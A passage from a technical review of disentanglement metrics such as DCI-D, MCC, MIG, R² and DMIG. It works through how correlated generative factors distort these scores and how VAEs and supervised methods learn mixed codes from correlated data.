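The second weight is zero if there is no noise or no correlation. With s = 0.25 and ρ = 0.8, the weights are 0.61/0.9225 = 0.66 and 0.20/0.9225 = 0.22. By symmetry, each code has an importance of 0.66 for its own factor and 0.22 for the other, or 75% and 25% of its total importance. The entropy of that split is 0.81 bits out of a possible 1, so DCI-D is about 0.19. With the same noise and independent factors, DCI-D would be 1.

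When the code for one factor is noisy, a probe can predict that factor better by also using the code for a correlated factor, just as knowing someone's foot length improves an estimate of their height when the height measurement is unreliable. But each code still responds to just one factor, so the encoder is as modular as before.

Even much less noise lowers DCI-D, which is only 0.85 at a noise variance of 0.01. The score also depends on how importance is defined. Squaring the weights would give 0.54, whereas taking their absolute values gives 0.19.

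Almudévar and Ortega found that DCI-D and the completeness score barely changed with dependence, probably because nothing in their codes obscured the factors' values. They built encoders by formula for four factors with five values each, and varied the dependence among the factors and the mixing in the codes separately. A second experiment added irrelevant variation to the codes, but its factors were independent and the variation was too small to hide their values. DCI-D falls only when codes are inaccurate and factors are correlated, and neither experiment combined the two. Codes from trained networks are seldom exact, so the finding understates how much correlation can lower their DCI-D scores.

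Their other results agree with the calculations above. MIG, SAP, the FactorVAE score and a modularity score were all below their maximum at the strongest dependence, even without mixing. But their formula makes all four factors identical at that setting. A clean code and a mixed code are then the same, and no metric could distinguish them, so the intermediate settings are more informative.

### Correlation hides mixing from MCC

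For MCC, the main problem is a mixed encoder that looks clean. Suppose each code contains its own factor and a share ε of the other, with ε between 0 and 1:

ẑ₁ = z₁ + εz₂

ẑ₂ = εz₁ + z₂

The factors again have variance 1 and correlation ρ. The covariance of z₁ and ẑ₁ is 1 + ερ, and the variance of ẑ₁ is 1 + ε² + 2ερ, so

Corr(z₁, ẑ₁) = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

The correlation of z₂ with ẑ₂ is the same. Swapping the codes would change the numerator to ε + ρ, which is never larger in absolute value, so MCC pairs each factor with its own code and equals this expression. At ε = 0.5, MCC is 1/√1.25 = 0.89 for independent factors and 1.45/√2.15 = 0.99 for ρ = 0.9. An encoder that adds half of one factor to the other therefore scores within about 0.01 of perfect when ρ = 0.9.

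The reason is clearer from the part of the code's variance that z₁ does not explain:

1 − Corr² = ε²(1 − ρ²) / (1 + ε² + 2ερ)

Only the part of z₂ that cannot be predicted from z₁ counts as contamination. At ε = 0.5, the contamination share falls from 20% at ρ = 0 to about 2% at ρ = 0.9. Negative correlation first increases contamination, lowering MCC to a minimum of √(1 − ε²), or 0.87, at ρ = −0.5. MCC then rises towards 1 as ρ approaches −1.

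Joshi and colleagues derived the same expression and tested it with more factors. They drew the factors from a normal distribution with the same correlation between every pair and compared a perfect encoder, which only rescaled the factors, with one that mixed them linearly. As the correlation rose, the mixing encoder's MCC approached that of the perfect encoder, and this bias grew with the number of factors. With five or more factors, the perfect encoder's MIG fell from about 0.8 to 0.2. The experiment provides little evidence about negative correlation, because ten factors cannot all have pairwise correlations below −0.11.

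They also state as a general result that MCC approaches 1 for a linear mixture as ρ approaches 1 or −1, but this isn't true of every mixture. As ρ approaches 1, the two factors turn into the same variable, and any weighted sum of them correlates perfectly with both unless the weights add up to zero. The weights in z₁ − z₂ do add up to zero, which is why the fully mixed encoder's MCC fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the table, and it falls to 0.5 in the limit. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that MCC would be exactly 1 for linearly mixed codes of causally related factors, but under the formula it only gets close to 1.

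### How much mixing is there at condition number 1?

DCI-D, by contrast, still detects the same mixture when the factors are correlated. To recover z₁, a linear probe has to undo the mixing, which takes weights in the ratio 1 to −ε whatever the correlation. DCI-D is 0.08 at ε = 0.5 and 0.56 at ε = 0.1 for any ρ strictly between −1 and 1, so even a small leak lowers the score a lot.

In a February 2026 preprint, Joshi and colleagues report that DCI-D drops to nearly zero under any non-trivial mixing, which they consider a false negative. They controlled the mixing through the mixing matrix's condition number κ, the ratio between the most and the least that the matrix stretches any direction. They use κ = 1 to represent an encoder without mixing.

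But κ does not measure mixing. A rotation has κ = 1 because it stretches every direction equally, yet a 45° rotation turns two factors into their sum and difference (up to sign and scale). An encoder that multiplies one factor by 50 and leaves the other unchanged has κ = 50, although it does not mix them.

The mixing matrix applies a random rotation to the factors, stretches them, and then applies another random rotation. Setting κ = 1 removes the stretching but leaves the rotations, so the factors stay mixed unless the implementation treats this case separately. A random rotation of ten factors usually spreads each factor over most of the codes. DCI-D was probably low because of the rotations, in which case a score near zero was correct for modularity. The experiment doesn't show how DCI-D responds to slight mixing, because κ doesn't control the amount of mixing.

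### Should the score of a fixed encoder change at all?

Joshi and colleagues define a correct metric as one whose score for a given encoder doesn't depend on the correlation among the factors. By this definition, the rise of MCC from 0.89 to 0.99 is an error.

Almudévar and Ortega agree that a clean encoder should always score 1, but they want a mixed encoder to score higher as the factors become more dependent. In their fruit example, a shape code that also responds to colour does little harm if bananas are nearly always yellow, because almost all the information in the code is still about shape. They therefore consider it a flaw that DCI-D hardly changed with dependence. By their standard, MCC should rise roughly as it does.

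Both positions are reasonable for different uses. For someone reading z₁ from ẑ₁ in the same population, contamination makes up only 2% of the code's variance at ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9. If the encoder is then used on a population in which the factors are independent, contamination rises to 20%, which the earlier MCC of 0.99 did not indicate. Changing one factor on its own causes the same problem, because raising z₂ by one unit moves ẑ₁ by half a unit, whatever the correlation was in the test data. Disentanglement is mostly supposed to help with new populations and with controlling factors separately, so invariance seems the better default.

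Under either view, MIG and SAP fail for the clean encoder, and so does DCI-D if the codes are noisy.

### R² is stable because it ignores linear mixing

Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors. It stayed at 1 at every correlation for both their perfect encoder and their linear mixture. But it is stable there only because invertible linear mixing doesn't affect it, whether or not the factors are correlated, so it cannot replace MCC or DCI-D as a test of separation.

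Even R² changes with correlation for some encoders. Suppose an encoder outputs z₁ and leaves out z₂. If the factors are independent, the average R² is 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8, the code for z₁ explains 64% of the variance in z₂, so the average rises to 0.82 even though z₂ is still missing. Joshi and colleagues observed this in their tests, where R² exceeded the fraction of factors kept whenever the factors were correlated. They define a metric as invariant only if correlation leaves every encoder's score unchanged, so R² should not count as invariant, although their summary table lists it as such.

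Yao and colleagues show that R² can be misleading when it is used to compare a single code with each factor in turn. They simulated three hidden variables that influence one another and trained a representation to capture only the first. Its R² was 0.998 for the first variable, but also 0.75 and 0.80 for the other two. They then added the other two variables to the representation. R² for those variables fell to 0.54 and 0.66, even though the representation now included them. Presumably the added terms partly cancelled the existing dependence.

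They used their representation to estimate the effect of one observed variable on another, adjusting for the first hidden variable as a confounder. Across the three models they compared, R² did not track the error in that estimate. They conclude that R² measures how predictable a factor is, which can differ greatly from whether the representation has isolated that factor when factors are causally dependent.

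### When factors are missing

DCI-D fell as Joshi and colleagues removed independent factors, even though they proved that it approaches 1. This could be because each factor's importances are scaled to add up to one, so a missing factor would still contribute a full share of importance, more or less at random.

If that share spreads evenly over the m codes that remain out of d, the score works out as

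DCI-D = (m/d) × (log m / log d)

For ten factors, this is 0.86 with nine codes, 0.35 with five and 0 with one, a steady decline like the one they saw. Their preprint mentions lasso in one place and boosted trees in another, so the curve and the proof may well use different versions of the score.

When factors are correlated, DCI-D can fall even without scaling. For the encoder that outputs only z₁, at a correlation of 0.8, a linear probe gives the single code a weight of 1 for z₁ and 0.8 for z₂. This split is almost even, so DCI-D is 0.01, whereas it would be 1 with independent factors. The code is perfectly pure in both cases. The score falls because z₁ helps predict z₂, not because the encoder omits z₂, which some might consider a good reason for a low score.

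### When some factors determine others

A representation can safely leave out a factor if the remaining factors determine it. In the circuit example, temperature and current determine resistance and voltage, so the last two can be left out. Joshi and colleagues ask whether metrics can distinguish this kind of omission from one that loses information.

The first experiment used ten factors, one of which was the cube of another (z₂ = z₁³). R² and DCI-D stayed near 1 when the encoder left out z₂, but fell once it also left out factors that the remaining ones did not determine. MCC was 1 throughout, as it was for independent factors.

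The DCI-D result depends partly on the number of factors. When the representation omits z₂, the code for z₁ predicts both factors equally well, so its modularity score falls. With ten factors, this has little effect on DCI-D, which is about 0.94 if importances are scaled. If the dataset had only z₁ and z₂, the same omission would reduce DCI-D to 0.

DCI-D can also penalise an encoder that keeps all the information about the factors, because a flexible probe can predict z₂ equally well from the code for z₂ or the code for z₁, and may use either. Joshi and colleagues observed a dip in DCI-D that shrank with more factors, but neither more factors nor more data removed it. Splitting importance evenly between the two codes would give a DCI-D of 0.83 with five factors and 0.98 with twenty.

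They correctly note that a linear probe avoids the dip when the factors are a normally distributed z₁ and its cube, but they are wrong that this is because z₁ and z₁³ are linearly unrelated. The correlation between the two is 3/√15, or about 0.77. The linear probe gives no weight to the other factor's code because each factor is already an exact linear function of its own code.

In a further test, one factor depended jointly on two others, as voltage V depends on current I and resistance R. R² and DCI-D penalized the omission of a redundant factor as if information had been lost. Joshi and colleagues conclude that no current metric detects redundancy involving several factors.

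That conclusion is too general for R², because the result depends on the range of the data and on the regression. If I and R are independent and both average zero, their product has no linear correlation with either, and a linear regression explains none of the variance in V. But resistance is positive in an ordinary circuit, and if I and R are each spread evenly between 1 and 2, a linear regression explains 98% of the variance. A regression that includes products would explain all of it in both cases.

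The circuit can also lower DCI-D for an encoder that outputs all four quantities cleanly. Resistance is a linear function of temperature in this example, so their two codes are exact substitutes in a linear regression, unlike z₁ and its cube. The probe can predict each factor from either code or from a mix of both, and all of these solutions fit the data equally well. If all the codes and factors have equal variance, DCI-D can be anywhere between 0.75 and 1 for the same perfect encoder.

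## What do models learn from correlated data?

Models trained on correlated data tend to learn codes that mix the correlated factors, at least when the training uses no labels. One reason is that unlabelled data never determine the true factors, even if the factors are independent. The other is that when the factors are correlated, the most common training methods fit the data better with mixed codes.

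### Unlabelled data cannot single out the factors

The first reason comes from earlier work on independent component analysis, which can recover independent sources from linear mixtures if the sources are not normally distributed. But Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the sources cannot be recovered from nonlinear mixtures without further assumptions.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of this result for disentanglement. For any two or more independent factors z with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that

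f(z) has the same distribution as z, and ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere for all i and j

The second condition means that every output of f depends on every factor, so f mixes them completely.

In the easiest example, two factors are independent and normal with variance 1, and so are their sum and difference when each is divided by √2. For factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, one can convert each to a normal variable by matching percentiles, rotate the pair, and convert back.

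Suppose a process g generates images from z. A second process that undoes f and then applies g would generate the same images from f(z), with the same probabilities. An encoder that is disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to f(z), and we cannot tell from unlabelled images, however many we have, which of the two is the true set of factors.

The theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. This is easy to check for normal factors by rescaling their sum and difference to equal variance, rotating them, and undoing the rescaling. The result has the same correlation as the original factors, so even a learner given that correlation in advance could not distinguish the rotated factors from the originals.

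Unsupervised training can still succeed if the network happens to favour the right solution. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets to see how often this happens. The random seed and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

### An independent prior favours mixed codes

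All six methods were variational autoencoders, or VAEs. The encoder of a VAE turns an image into a probability distribution over codes, and a decoder reconstructs the image from a sample of that distribution. Training maximises

E[log p(x | ẑ)] − β KL(q(ẑ | x) ‖ p(ẑ))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the encoder's distribution q close to a fixed prior p(ẑ), in which all codes are independent. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. A standard VAE uses β = 1, and the β-VAE uses a larger value. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE add a separate penalty on dependence among the codes.

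Träuble and colleagues proved that if the prior is independent and the true factors are not, a model can fit the data perfectly only if it is entangled. In a disentangled model, each factor is a function of a single code. The prior makes the codes independent, so the factors of the generated images are independent too. Such a model would generate far more tall people with short feet than the data contain, because it would draw height and foot length independently. An entangled model avoids this with codes such as the sum and difference of the two factors, which are independent for normal factors with equal variance.

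A disentangled representation needs extra bits to encode each image, at least as many as the mutual information between the factors. For two normal factors this minimum is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), or 0.74 bits per image at a correlation of 0.8, 0.16 bits at 0.45 and 0.03 bits at 0.2. The pressure to mix the factors therefore grows steeply with the correlation.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- A smooth, invertible function must be able to turn the factors into independent codes. This requires continuous factors, whereas those in the benchmarks take a limited number of values, and it excludes factors that others determine completely.
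- The image must determine its factors. The proof equates a mismatch in the distribution of factors with a mismatch in the distribution of images, and with very noisy images the second can be smaller than the first.
- The prior must stay fixed and independent. A model with a correlated prior could be disentangled and still fit perfectly, but so could the rotated alternatives described above.

The result also applies to a perfect fit, which no trained VAE achieves. The network may still have a bias towards separate codes that is strong enough to outweigh a fraction of a bit per image, so only experiments can show what happens in practice.

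### What the VAEs learned

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them without supervision. They used three image datasets: Shapes3D, dSprites (simple flat shapes) and MPI3D (a robot arm). In each dataset, they correlated one pair of factors by sampling images close to a diagonal, as described earlier, and drew all other factors evenly and independently. They used the same six VAE methods as the 2019 study, each with six regularisation strengths and five random seeds, giving 180 models for every combination of dataset and correlation strength.

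For object size and viewing angle in Shapes3D, band widths of σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 correspond to correlation coefficients of roughly 0.8, 0.45 and 0.2.

Changing a code gradually and decoding the results shows what the code represents. At the two stronger settings, two codes typically controlled both size and viewing angle. One moved along the diagonal, the major axis of the correlation, so that both factors changed together as they do in the data. The other moved across the diagonal, along the minor axis. These axes are essentially the sum and difference of the two factors. For normal factors, any rotation of the rescaled sum and difference would fit equally well, so the likelihood argument alone does not explain why models arrive at these two axes. Träuble and colleagues point to earlier theoretical work that found that VAEs favour locally perpendicular directions like those of principal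 component analysis.

A pairwise entanglement score measured how much the learned codes mixed two factors. To compute it, one first uses boosted decision trees to estimate how important each code is for each factor. One then links each code to every factor for which its importance exceeds a threshold, and raises the threshold until the links no longer connect the two factors. The score is the threshold at which the connection breaks, so a high score means that the two factors share important codes.

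| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Independent | Typical other pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: size, viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Shapes3D: colour, size | 0.29 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.07 |
| Shapes3D: colour, viewing angle | 0.25 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.09–0.10 |
| dSprites: orientation, horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of the arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

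The effect is large in Shapes3D and much smaller in the other two datasets, though its size in dSprites depends on the measure. When Träuble and colleagues computed the score from mutual information instead of tree importances, the dSprites score rose from 0.14 with independent factors to 0.34 with correlated ones. The mutual information score for MPI3D was already 0.49 with independent factors and rose only to 0.54, so VAEs seem to mix the arm's two movements whether or not they are correlated.

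The results by method fit the theory well. In Shapes3D with independent factors, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE had the lowest scores for size and viewing angle, 0.03 and 0.05, where lower is better. When the correlation was strongest, they had the highest scores, 0.48 and 0.41. Their penalty on dependent codes helps when the factors are independent but makes the results worse when the factors are correlated.

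Models that mixed the correlated factors could still handle unfamiliar combinations of them. Träuble and colleagues took the σ = 0.2 model with the highest DCI score and gave it images with sizes and angles that practically never occurred together in training. The model reconstructed them correctly, and their codes extended the regular grid that the training images formed. So the model seems to have learned both factors but placed them on the wrong axes. However, this evidence comes from inspecting a handful of models, so it gives little indication of how often this holds.

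### Why the usual scores missed it

Träuble and colleagues computed the standard metrics over all factors and found no clear trend with correlation strength on either correlated or uncorrelated test data. They attributed this partly to averaging, since the metrics combine many factors and only two of them were correlated.

A calculation for DCI-D shows how much averaging can hide. Shapes3D has six factors. Suppose that four codes are perfect and the other two each have equal importance for size and viewing angle. The entropy of an even split between two factors is log 2, so each mixed code scores

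1 − log 2 / log 6 = 0.61

and if all codes carry equal weight, the whole representation scores (4 + 2 × 0.61) / 6 = 0.87. Completely mixing one pair therefore costs only 0.13. Differences between random seeds can easily be that large. If one computes DCI-D for the two correlated factors alone, the same codes score 0.

When Träuble and colleagues restricted the metrics to the correlated pair, DCI tracked the mixing, but the other metrics still showed weak trends or none. This is not surprising for the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, because a mixed encoder can score perfectly on both. MIG may have failed because correlated test data can raise its score for a mixed encoder, as described in the previous section.

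An average score is therefore also a poor way to choose a model. Of the 180 models trained at σ = 0.2, the one with the highest DCI score mixed size and viewing angle.

### Fixing the codes with a few labels or with pairs

If a model has only put the factors on the wrong axes, a small labelled sample should be enough to correct it. Träuble and colleagues used labels for the two correlated factors to find the two codes that mattered most for those factors. They then fitted a linear regression from these codes to the factors and replaced the codes with its predictions.

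With 100 labelled images, about 0.02% of Shapes3D, the score for size and viewing angle at σ = 0.2 fell from 0.38 to 0.17. It fell only slightly further, to 0.15, with 1,000 or 10,000 labels, compared with 0.07 for a typical uncorrelated pair. At σ = 0.4, 100 labels lowered the score from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the level of other pairs.

A linear correction fails when the mixture involves more than two codes, or when a factor such as colour has no natural order. In those cases, a small neural network trained on 1,000 labelled images with independent factors reduced the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but the score for colour and viewing angle only from 0.25 to 0.20.

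The second remedy trains the model on pairs of images that differ in exactly one factor, without labelling which one. For each pair, the method treats the code that differs most as the one that changed and averages the other codes across the two images. This loses no information in a clean encoder, where each factor has its own code. In a sum-and-difference encoder, however, a change in size alters both codes, so averaging one of them destroys information that the decoder needs.

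Training on pairs worked much better than the correction with labels. Träuble and colleagues trained 360 models on pairs that respected the correlation, so a correlated factor could usually change only slightly within a pair. DCI was often perfect, regardless of correlation strength. They trained another 1,020 models, some at σ = 0.1, on pairs in which the experimenters could intervene on factors, and got similar results.

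However, the pairs contain a lot of information, because someone has to know that only one factor differs. Neighbouring video frames may come close to this, but nobody can photograph the same person with a different sex, so the method cannot be used for many questions of fairness. If one factor completely determines another, no such pairs exist.

### Labels for every image do not solve it either

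Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) show in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that the problem remains even when every training image has labels for all the factors. They gave each factor its own part of the representation and compared three ways of training it: predicting the labels only, predicting them while making the parts independent, and predicting them while making the parts conditionally independent.

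The paper's simplest example has two normal factors with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The learner observes each factor with some noise, x₁ = z₁ + noise and x₂ = z₂ + noise, and must predict both factors. The paper gives the noise variance as 0.01, but its results match 0.1.

| Training objective | Prediction of z₁ | Variance explained, ρ = 0.8 | Variance explained, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
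| Labels only | 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂ | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Labels and independence | 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂ | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Labels and conditional independence | x₁ only | 90.9% | 90.9% |

With only labels for supervision, the learner uses x₂ to compensate for the noise in x₁. A probe did the same with noisy codes in the previous section, but here the compensation becomes part of the encoder. The label-based correction in Shapes3D also relied on regression with correlated data, which may be why it never lowered the score for the strongly correlated pair to the level of the other pairs.

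Requiring independent codes makes the problem worse, because such codes must lose information about at least one of the correlated factors. If ẑ₁ determined z₁ and ẑ₂ determined z₂, the codes would share at least as much information as the factors do, so they could not be independent. An unsupervised VAE can avoid this loss by mixing the factors in its codes, but here the labels tie each code to its own factor.

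Funke and colleagues instead require

I(ẑ₁; ẑ₂ | z₁) = 0 and I(ẑ₁; ẑ₂ | z₂) = 0

A code that contains only z₁ and independent noise satisfies the first condition, because only the noise remains once z₁ is known. Adding some of z₂ to the code violates it. The conditions allow the dependence that comes from the factors themselves and rule out any other.

For images, they enforce this with a second network. They take images with the same value of one factor, such as all the smiling faces, and shuffle the remaining parts of the representation among them. The second network learns to distinguish shuffled representations from real ones, and the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable.

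One test of the method used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with images selected so that the labels "male" and "smiling" had a correlation of 0.8. On uncorrelated test images, DCI-D averaged 0.46 with labels only, 0.60 with independence and 0.81 with conditional independence. The corresponding MIG scores were 0.51, 0.46 and 0.67. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores were practically 1 for all three, so they did not reveal these differences.

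The gain was largest for rare combinations. The model trained only on labels misclassified 49% of the men who were not smiling, and conditional independence cut this to 25%, but errors rose from 5% to 9% on smiling men and from 4% to 9% on non-smiling women. That seems a good trade if the population may change, but not if it will stay as it was in training.

The proof that the conditions lead to the right solution covers only the linear case with normally distributed variables, and the shuffling works only for categorical factors. The method also assumes that someone has already listed the factors that matter.

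Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, found that the assumption of conditional independence given the label can fail badly. Suppose the factors are a person's activity and identity, and "walking" includes both strolling and brisk walking. If one person mostly strolls and another mostly walks briskly, the type of walk is correlated with identity even among examples labelled "walking". Enforcing conditional independence then removes information about the type of walk, which the model may need to distinguish brisk walking from running.

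Hu and Chen built such a case from coloured handwritten digits. The label recorded only whether a digit was even or odd, while the individual digits were correlated with colour. When they reversed the correlations at test time, a model trained only on the labels reached 79.2% accuracy, and the method of Funke and colleagues reached 58.5%, not far above guessing. Hu and Chen's method, which repeatedly groups the representations into clusters and conditions on these clusters instead of the label, reached 85.2%. It also performed best on the six other datasets they tried.

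The digit test contains, by design, the kind of hidden group that the new method looks for, so the size of its lead there is not surprising. The older method's failure is more informative. However, these figures measure accuracy, and a model can predict one factor reliably without separating all of them.

### Do newer unsupervised methods cope better?

The VAEs in the 2021 study are no longer the strongest unsupervised methods. Roth and colleagues later tested a β-VAE on Shapes3D with up to three correlated pairs at σ = 0.1 (a correlation of about 0.95). On uncorrelated images, its median DCI-D was 0.71 after training without correlation, 0.72 with one correlated pair, 0.56 with two and 0.37 with three. The first pair did not lower the score, much as the calculation above would suggest. Adding their training term, which encourages all combinations of code values to occur, raised the four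 scores to 0.91, 0.81, 0.68 and 0.48.

The 2025 paper *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* describes a method that swaps randomly chosen codes between two images and decodes the result. Training rewards the encoder if a separate image-generating model scores the new image as realistic, and if encoding that image gives back the swapped codes.

On Shapes3D this method had a DCI score of 0.84 with independent factors and 0.80, 0.81 and 0.80 with one, two and three correlated pairs. The correlation was very strong, although the paper describes it as "0.1 correlation". The test follows the procedure of Roth and colleagues, in which 0.1 is the value of σ and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. The result is therefore more impressive than the paper's description suggests.

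If the codes had completely mixed all three pairs, DCI-D would be at most about 0.61 by the calculation above, so a score of 0.80 is good evidence that they did not. The size of the method's lead over the others is less certain because the correlated results come from only three random seeds each, the method uses a much more powerful decoder than a β-VAE, and the paper does not specify whether the test images were also correlated.

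It is also unclear why the method works. Swapping the codes of an encoder that separates the factors produces combinations that are almost absent from strongly correlated data, while swapping codes for the factors' sums and differences produces mostly familiar ones. If the image-generating model had learned the correlation exactly, the reward for realism would favour mixed codes, just as an independent prior does. The paper argues that its objective does not penalise correlated factors, but this is probably true only if the image-generating model rates an unusual combination as realistic when all its parts look normal.

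### Which correlations the tests cover

The strongest correlation Träuble and colleagues tested, about 0.8, is close to the 0.79 between footprint length and height in the pooled sample of men and women. Their results also suggest that serious mixing in Shapes3D begins at a correlation somewhere between 0.2 and 0.45, but they tested no values in between.

A larger gap is that none of these experiments tested weak correlations among many factors. Real data may well look more like this than like one strong correlation among otherwise independent factors. With ten normal factors and a correlation of 0.2 between every pair, a disentangled model with an independent prior loses 0.71 bits per image, almost as much as with a single pair correlated at 0.8. In the closest experiment, Roth and colleagues correlated one factor with all the others at σ = 0.2, and the β-VAE's DCI-D on Shapes3D fell from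 0.71 to 0.38.

In nearly all the image benchmarks, the dependence between factors also has the same shape, a straight band of constant width. Träuble and colleagues caution against applying their conclusions to strongly nonlinear relationships.

A narrow band also removes some combinations almost entirely, but in CelebA, a correlation of 0.8 between two balanced labels leaves each rare combination with 5% of the images. A method that needs a few examples of every combination could therefore pass the CelebA test and fail the others.

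## Can a metric be corrected for dependent factors?

Several corrected metrics give a perfect encoder a perfect score no matter how strongly the factors depend on each other. Scoring an imperfect encoder is harder, partly because researchers disagree about what its score should be.

### What should a corrected score do?

Joshi and colleagues want the score to depend on the encoder alone, because any change in a fixed encoder's score must come from the data. Almudévar and Ortega want the score of an encoder that mixes factors to rise as the factors become more dependent, partly because mixing can make up for an inaccurate code. For example, if a yellow fruit is probably a banana, a code that captures shape poorly can predict it better by also responding to colour.

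The half-mixed encoder, which outputs z₁ and z₁ + z₂ for two balanced binary factors, shows how large the gain can be when someone predicts z₂ from the second code. If the factors are independent, the sum is 1 half the time, which gives no information about z₂, so the best guess is right 75% of the time. If the factors agree 90% of the time, the best guess is right 95% of the time, but only as long as the population stays the same.

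Almudévar and Ortega do not apply their own standard throughout. When they test metrics on trained networks, they require each metric's relationship to performance to stay stable as dependence varies, reasoning that the encoder has not changed. Joshi and colleagues make essentially the same argument. The two requirements are compatible, since encoders can keep the same ranking while all their scores rise, but it is hard to see why the argument should apply to the ranking and not to the scores.

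### Dividing by what the other factor leaves over

The simplest correction rescales MIG. With 90% agreement, MIG for the clean encoder falls to 0.47, which is exactly the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about one factor once the other is known. The dependency-aware mutual information gap, or DMIG, which Watcharasupat and Lerch proposed in 2021, divides by this remaining uncertainty instead of the factor's full entropy:

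DMIG(zₖ) = [I(ẑ_a; zₖ) − I(ẑ_b; zₖ)] / H(zₖ | z_l)

Here ẑ_a is the code assigned to zₖ, ẑ_b is the most informative of the other codes, and z_l is the factor assigned to ẑ_b. The clean encoder gets 0.47 / 0.47 = 1.

The formula requires knowing which code is meant for which factor. Latte, a software library of disentanglement metrics, assumes that the codes are in the same order as the factors unless the user specifies otherwise. That suits supervised training, but after unsupervised training the user has to match the codes to the factors first. If ẑ_b has no assigned factor, the denominator reverts to H(zₖ), which can change the score a lot. For example, suppose the clean encoder gains a third, unassigned code that duplicates z₂. The two copies tie for second place on z₁, and DMIG for z₁ is either 1 or 0.47, depending on how the program breaks the tie.

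At 90% agreement, the half-mixed encoder has a DMIG of 0.21 for z₁ and 0.79 for z₂. The average is 0.5, the same as with independent factors, so here the correction achieves the invariance that Joshi and colleagues want. The fully mixed encoder, which outputs the sum and the difference, also keeps its average of 0. But its individual scores are 1.71 for z₁ and −1.71 for z₂, because the sum holds 0.9 bits of information about each factor and the difference only 0.1.

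Latte also includes a version that starts from the codes, the dependency-aware latent information gap, or DLIG:

DLIG(ẑⱼ) = [I(ẑⱼ; z_a) − I(ẑⱼ; z_b)] / H(z_a | z_b)

Here z_a is the factor assigned to the code, and z_b is whichever other factor the code holds most information about. DLIG cannot exceed 1. The chain rule of mutual information turns the numerator into

I(ẑⱼ; z_a | z_b) − I(ẑⱼ; z_b | z_a)

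The first term is at most H(z_a | z_b) and the second cannot be negative, so a score of 1 requires the code to carry no further information about z_b once z_a is known. This is the definition of modularity that makes sense for dependent factors. DLIG is probably the better choice when modularity is the main concern.

DLIG's weakness is that it compares the code's own factor with only one other factor, and correlation can change which one. Suppose the code for z₁ captures z₁ completely and also holds 0.3 bits about a third factor, independent of the other two. If z₁ and z₂ are independent, DLIG uses the third factor for the comparison and equals 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If z₁ and z₂ agree 90% of the time, the code holds 0.53 bits about z₂, more than it holds about the third factor, so DLIG uses z₂ instead. DLIG then rises to 1, even though the code still holds 0.3 bits about the third factor.

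Both corrections become unstable when the factors are very strongly dependent. If the two factors agree 99% of the time, only 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain, so an error of 0.02 bits in the estimated gap moves the score by 0.25. The same error would move the score by 0.02 if the factors were independent. When one factor completely determines the other, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

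### Minimality and sufficiency

Almudévar and Ortega drop the gap altogether. Their setup also includes nuisances, which are properties of the input that do not matter for the task, such as the shadows in a photograph of fruit. They want four things from a code ẑⱼ meant for factor zᵢ:

- Once zᵢ is known, the code carries no information about the other factors.
- Once zᵢ is known, the code carries no information about the nuisances.
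- Once the code is known, the other codes add no information about zᵢ.
- The representation as a whole holds all the information about zᵢ that the input does.

They reduce these to two conditions. A code is minimal if all its information is about its own factor, that is, I(ẑⱼ; x | zᵢ) = 0. It is sufficient if it contains all the input's information about that factor, that is, I(zᵢ; x | ẑⱼ) = 0. They prove that a minimal code has the first two properties in the list, and that sufficiency is equivalent to the last two.

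They then describe the four properties as equivalent to minimality and sufficiency together, which is more than they prove. Suppose z₁, z₂ and a nuisance are independent coin flips, and a code records z₁ and whether z₂ matches the nuisance. Given z₁, the code contains no information about z₂ alone or the nuisance alone, but it is not minimal because it depends on the two jointly. Almudévar and Ortega mention such joint effects as a reason to measure minimality directly, which seems right.

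The scores turn the two conditions into proportions:

minimality of ẑⱼ = maxᵢ I(ẑⱼ; zᵢ) / I(ẑⱼ; x)

sufficiency for zᵢ = maxⱼ I(zᵢ; ẑⱼ) / I(zᵢ; x)

The overall scores are averages over the codes and over the factors. In practice, one sorts continuous values into bins, and the denominators are then the entropies H(ẑⱼ) and H(zᵢ). Sufficiency is then MIG without the subtraction. Dependence doesn't lower a clean encoder's score because no second code enters the formula.

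The table compares the four scores as the factors range from independent to agreeing 90% of the time. DMIG and DLIG are averages, with each code assigned to the factor in the same position.

| Encoder | DMIG | DLIG | Minimality | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Half-mixed | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.67 → 0.83 | 0.75 → 0.95 |
| Fully mixed | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0.33 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.90 |
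| Both codes copy z₁ | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 0.50 → 0.77 |

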